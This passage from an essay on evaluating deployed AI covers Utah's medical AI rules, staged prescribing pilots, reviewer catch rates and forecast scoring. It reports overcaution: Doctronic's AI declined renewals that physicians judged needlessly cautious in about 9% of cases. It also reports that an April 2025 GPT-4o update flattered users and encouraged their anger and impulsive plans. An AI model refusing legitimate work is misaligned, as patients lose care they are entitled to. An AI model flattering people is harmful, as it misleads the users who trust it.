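Two features of the congressional rules would transfer better. Congress applies its threshold to gross rather than net effects. If an AI prevented 3,000 wrong payments but caused 3,000 wrong refusals, the net change in errors would be zero even though 6,000 cases had a different outcome. The House also requires a qualitative assessment of the 20 years after the ten-year budget period. A similar statement in an AI assessment could cover slow effects, such as loss of skill, that appear after the period covered by the main estimate.

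Utah has drafted a threshold based on what a system does. According to Nonalgorithmic's *Utah tested autonomous AI. Now it writes down the rules of engagement* (2026), a bill that state officials posted on 24 November would divide medical AI into three classes. An assistive system takes no clinical action until a licensed provider decides. A directive system follows an approved protocol and acts before review. An integrated autonomous system diagnoses, treats or prescribes without meaningful review. Regardless of cost, systems that act without prior review would need a temporary agreement with the state to operate.

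The draft also lists practices that don't count as meaningful review, including checking only a sample, checking after the patient has received the result, and review by someone with too many cases or too little time. If the benefits agency used the same test, a rise in claims could move its AI into a stricter class without any change to the software, because reviewers would have less time for each claim and their approval would eventually become a formality.

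A sensible trigger for AI would combine this test with the severity of the possible harm and the number of people affected. It should also cover any system for which break-even screening shows that a plausible reaction could eliminate the benefit.

### An alarm level for the catch rate

Officials often lack an agreed standard for how well an AI must perform. *States split on regulating AI in medicine* (Tanner, 2026) quotes Brian Anderson, head of the Coalition for Health AI, asking whether 95%, 80% or 70% accuracy is good enough for an algorithm that detects sepsis, and saying, "We don't know the answer to these questions."

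The benefits agency can calculate an answer for its own reviewers. With 1,200,000 claims, the AI makes 72,000 errors on ordinary claims. If another 6,000 payments reach fraudsters, the agency does worse than without the AI once reviewers miss more than 44,000 of those errors. The break-even catch rate is therefore

1 − (44,000 ÷ 72,000) = 38.9%.

In the original screening, with no extra claims or fraud, it was 16.7%. The higher figure makes a good alarm level because it already allows for the other reactions. (It treats the 6,000 payments as fixed. If better checking also stopped more fraud, the level would be 37.9%.)

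The agency should start investigating before the measured rate falls to the break-even level of 38.9%, because its measurements are noisy. If it plants 100 errors a month and combines three months of results, the margin of error is about 5.5 percentage points. The true rate could therefore be at the break-even level once the combined reading falls below about 44%, and the agency should investigate at that point. If the true rate were still 50%, chance alone would produce such a low reading only about one time in 40.

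In the earlier example where the catch rate drifts from 50% towards 30%, the true rate reaches 44% after three months and 38.9% after seven. An early warning would give the agency a few months to retrain reviewers or reduce their workload. The agency also has to decide in advance what it will do if those measures fail, such as sending half of all claims back to staff. Otherwise, managers who have already paid for the system will be tempted to find reasons to dismiss the warning.

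### Releasing a system in stages

An agency can avoid having to make some predictions by giving the system to a few people, measuring what happens, and expanding access only if the results are good. Utah is using this method for AI that prescribes medicine. The Utah Department of Commerce says it wants data on how AI works in practice before it changes state law permanently.

On 5 October 2026, the company Nolla Health began a one-year pilot in which an AI issues first prescriptions for acne creams and other topical treatments. It has three stages:

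1. For the first 100 patients, physicians approve every prescription before the patient receives it.
2. For roughly the next 500 patients, the AI issues prescriptions itself and a physician reviews each case afterwards.
3. After that, a physician reviews only a sample.

Accounts of the later stages differ. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) describes daily reviews in the second stage and weekly samples in the third. ABC News' *Medical company announces program for 'AI-powered prescriptions' in Utah* (2026), which relies on the company's announcement, describes reviews at least weekly, then a monthly review of a 10% sample plus every case with a side effect or a referral to a physician. The first stage must last at least four weeks and the second at least eight. To move to the next stage, the company needs 95% agreement with physicians, no serious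 adverse events and written approval from the state.

The conditions matter as much as the stages because they make stopping the default. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy and Nolla Health* (2026) also limits the company to the activities in its proposal and requires a plan for monitoring risks. KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments* reports that Nolla Health must send the state its number of patients and any outcomes it has observed each month.

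Utah's older pilot, in which an AI from the company Doctronic renews existing prescriptions for chronic conditions, shows what a first stage can reveal. Stanford Health Policy's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program* says that physicians will check the first 250 patients in real time and the next 1,000 afterwards. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* gives results for the first five months. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and reviewing physicians agreed with 91% of those recommendations. It declined to renew in the other 28%, and physicians considered 31% of those decisions overly cautious, or about 9% of all cases. Doctronic's own physicians made these judgements, and the state has begun an independent review.

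The pilot also revealed a user reaction that a test on old cases couldn't have shown. Doctronic's co-chief executive, Matt Pavelle, said many patients came back almost immediately to renew a second or third prescription.

But the company may react to the results too. Its other chief executive, Adam Oskowitz, said the company could "tune the system" to approve more renewals. That may help patients, but the first-stage results would then describe a more cautious system than the one later patients use. A state that allows such changes should repeat at least part of the first stage.

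In April 2026, Utah's Medical Licensing Board asked the state to suspend Doctronic's pilot. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026) refused on the grounds that a physician still reviewed every renewal. It added that the state could change or cancel the pilot if it missed its safety benchmarks. Tanner reports that the pilot was still in its first phase in November, so the stages haven't been a formality. The advocacy group Public Citizen objects in its *Letter to Utah Office of AI Policy* (2026) that such designs make human review occasional instead of continuous. Utah's draft law supports part of this objection, because under it the reviews in Nolla Health's second and third stages would not count as meaningful.

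### What small stages miss

A hundred patients are enough to expose a badly faulty system but too few to measure a good one precisely. If each patient has one prescription, an AI that physicians would agree with 92% of the time in the long run has an 18% chance of reaching 95% agreement among 100 patients. One with a long-run rate of 96% has a 21% chance of falling short of 95%. Nolla Health says clinicians had agreed with more than 96% of its AI's recommendations before the pilot.

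Physicians may also agree with an AI for reasons other than its accuracy. Nonalgorithmic describes a study at Brown University in which 652 adults considered a malpractice case against a radiologist who had missed a bleed in the brain. The share who sided with the patient was 56.3% when the case involved no AI and 72.9% when an AI had flagged the bleed. Physicians who expect this kind of blame have a reason to go along with the AI, which would raise the agreement rate without making patients safer.

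Rare harms are even harder to detect. If a treatment seriously harms one patient in 1,000, there is a 90% chance (0.999¹⁰⁰) that none of the first 100 patients will be seriously harmed, and a 61% chance that none of the first 500 will be. Finding no serious harm among 500 patients is consistent with a true rate as high as 0.6%, or 600 serious harms among 100,000 patients.

The third stage may not make up for this. Suppose the AI writes 2,000 prescriptions a month and two contain a dangerous mistake. A random 10% sample has only a 19% chance of including at least one of them. Reviewing every reported side effect helps only with harms that patients notice and report.

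Learning about reactions through repeated releases also takes a lot of data. In the earlier example with ten parameters and a tolerance of 0.01, Farina and Perdomo's method needed about 46 releases. Those releases would require roughly 10 ÷ 0.01² = 100,000 cases in total, or about 2,200 each, again ignoring constants and smaller factors. Halving the tolerance adds only about seven releases but quadruples the number of cases.

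Some effects won't show up in physicians' case reviews, however careful the reviews are. Nolla Health's first two stages could finish in twelve weeks, which is too soon to tell whether its physicians will become less careful. A few hundred acne patients are also too few to change how many dermatologists a state trains or what those dermatologists charge, although a service that costs $4.99 a month might change both if most patients switched to it.

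Releasing a system in stages limits how many people suffer an irreversible harm. It works best when harm grows in proportion to use and the owner can withdraw the system. An acne app meets both conditions reasonably well. A developer can't recall copies of a model that people have downloaded, so an assessor has to predict reactions before that kind of release.

### The update that users liked

A developer can measure users' reactions before release and still miss the harm. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, which about 500 million people used each week. The update made the model flatter people and encourage their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. OpenAI began to withdraw it three days later.

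In May 2025, OpenAI explained why its tests had missed the update's flattery. Its standard evaluations had looked good, and the small number of users who tried the update in a trial had seemed to like it. Some expert testers had felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for flattery and trusted the positive results. The update also made more use of users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in training, which OpenAI believed had weakened the training signal that kept flattery in check.

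People tend to like flattery, so their approval was a poor measure of whether the model served them well. A larger trial would only have measured that approval more precisely, which would probably have made the mistake worse. OpenAI also acknowledged that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and hadn't fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. The benefits agency would make a similar mistake if it judged the AI by claimants' satisfaction, because people who received money by mistake would rate it highly.

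The withdrawal shows why being able to reverse a release quickly is useful. But restoring the old model did not undo whatever people had already done with the new one's encouragement. OpenAI later said it would block a release over problems with a model's behaviour even if it could not measure them well and the user trials looked good. An assessment should likewise allow a release to be delayed over a serious reaction from people or markets, even if nobody can measure that reaction yet.

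### Scoring forecasts and revising the inputs

An assessor can learn from a release only by comparing the results with forecasts recorded beforehand. Suppose the agency had used the default values from the earlier example, and the case with fraud after retraining had then occurred.

| Input | Forecast | Outcome | Effect on wrong decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in claims | 10% | 20% | +3,600 |
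| Catch rate | 40% | 30% | +7,200 |
| Payments to fraudsters | 2,000 | 3,000 | +1,000 |
| Total wrong decisions | 41,600 | 53,400 | +11,800 |

The forecast was too low by 11,800, and the catch rate accounts for most of the gap. The table changes the inputs one at a time from top to bottom. Changing the catch rate first would attribute 6,600 of the gap to it and 4,200 to claims, but the catch rate would still be the input to improve first.

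If the agency checks only the total, a forecast can look accurate by luck. Suppose it expects claims to rise by 5% and reviewers to catch 40% of errors, and so forecasts 37,800 wrong decisions before counting fraud. If claims actually rise by 26% and reviewers catch 50% of errors, the total is also 37,800, which matches the forecast even though both inputs were wrong.

Ranges need a different score because a forecaster can always be right by making them very wide. Statisticians use an interval score, which adds a penalty for misses to the width of the range. For a range meant to cover the middle two-thirds of possibilities, the score is

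width + 6 × distance by which the outcome falls outside,

and lower is better. If the catch rate turns out to be 30%, a forecast of 35–45% scores 10 + (6 × 5) = 40. A vaguer forecast of 25–55% scores 30, and a precise and correct one of 28–34% scores only 6. Over many assessments, about two-thirds of outcomes should fall inside the ranges. If only 12 out of 30 do, the ranges are too narrow.

Elmendorf notes that Congress's scorekeepers adjust the inputs to their models as new evidence appears. An AI assessor can do this with a weighted average, so that one unusual year doesn't replace everything known before. Suppose the agency considers its default catch rate of 40% as reliable as a test with 300 planted errors. If it then plants 1,200 errors and reviewers catch 30% of them, the revised forecast is

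(300 × 40% + 1,200 × 30%) ÷ 1,500 = 32%.

A forecast can also be wrong because other conditions changed. The Congressional Budget Office measured the 2025 tax law against a January 2025 baseline, and warns that actual outcomes will differ from its estimates because later changes to tariffs and immigration policy interact with the law. A recession could similarly raise benefit claims. The benefits agency should therefore compare its forecast of extra claims with the difference between offices that have the AI and offices that don't, rather than with the national total.

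Sometimes a forecast fails because people acted on it. If the agency predicts that reviewers will catch only 30% of errors, retrains them, and then measures 45%, the original forecast may still have been good. The agency should record what it did in response to each warning, or it will penalise the forecasts that were most useful.

The record will also be incomplete, because an agency observes outcomes only for the systems it uses. It will eventually discover that it was too optimistic about a bad system it adopted, but not that it was too pessimistic about a good system it rejected. Assessors who learn only from these results could become too cautious. Small pilots of some systems that narrowly failed their assessment would help correct this, provided any harm would be minor and reversible.
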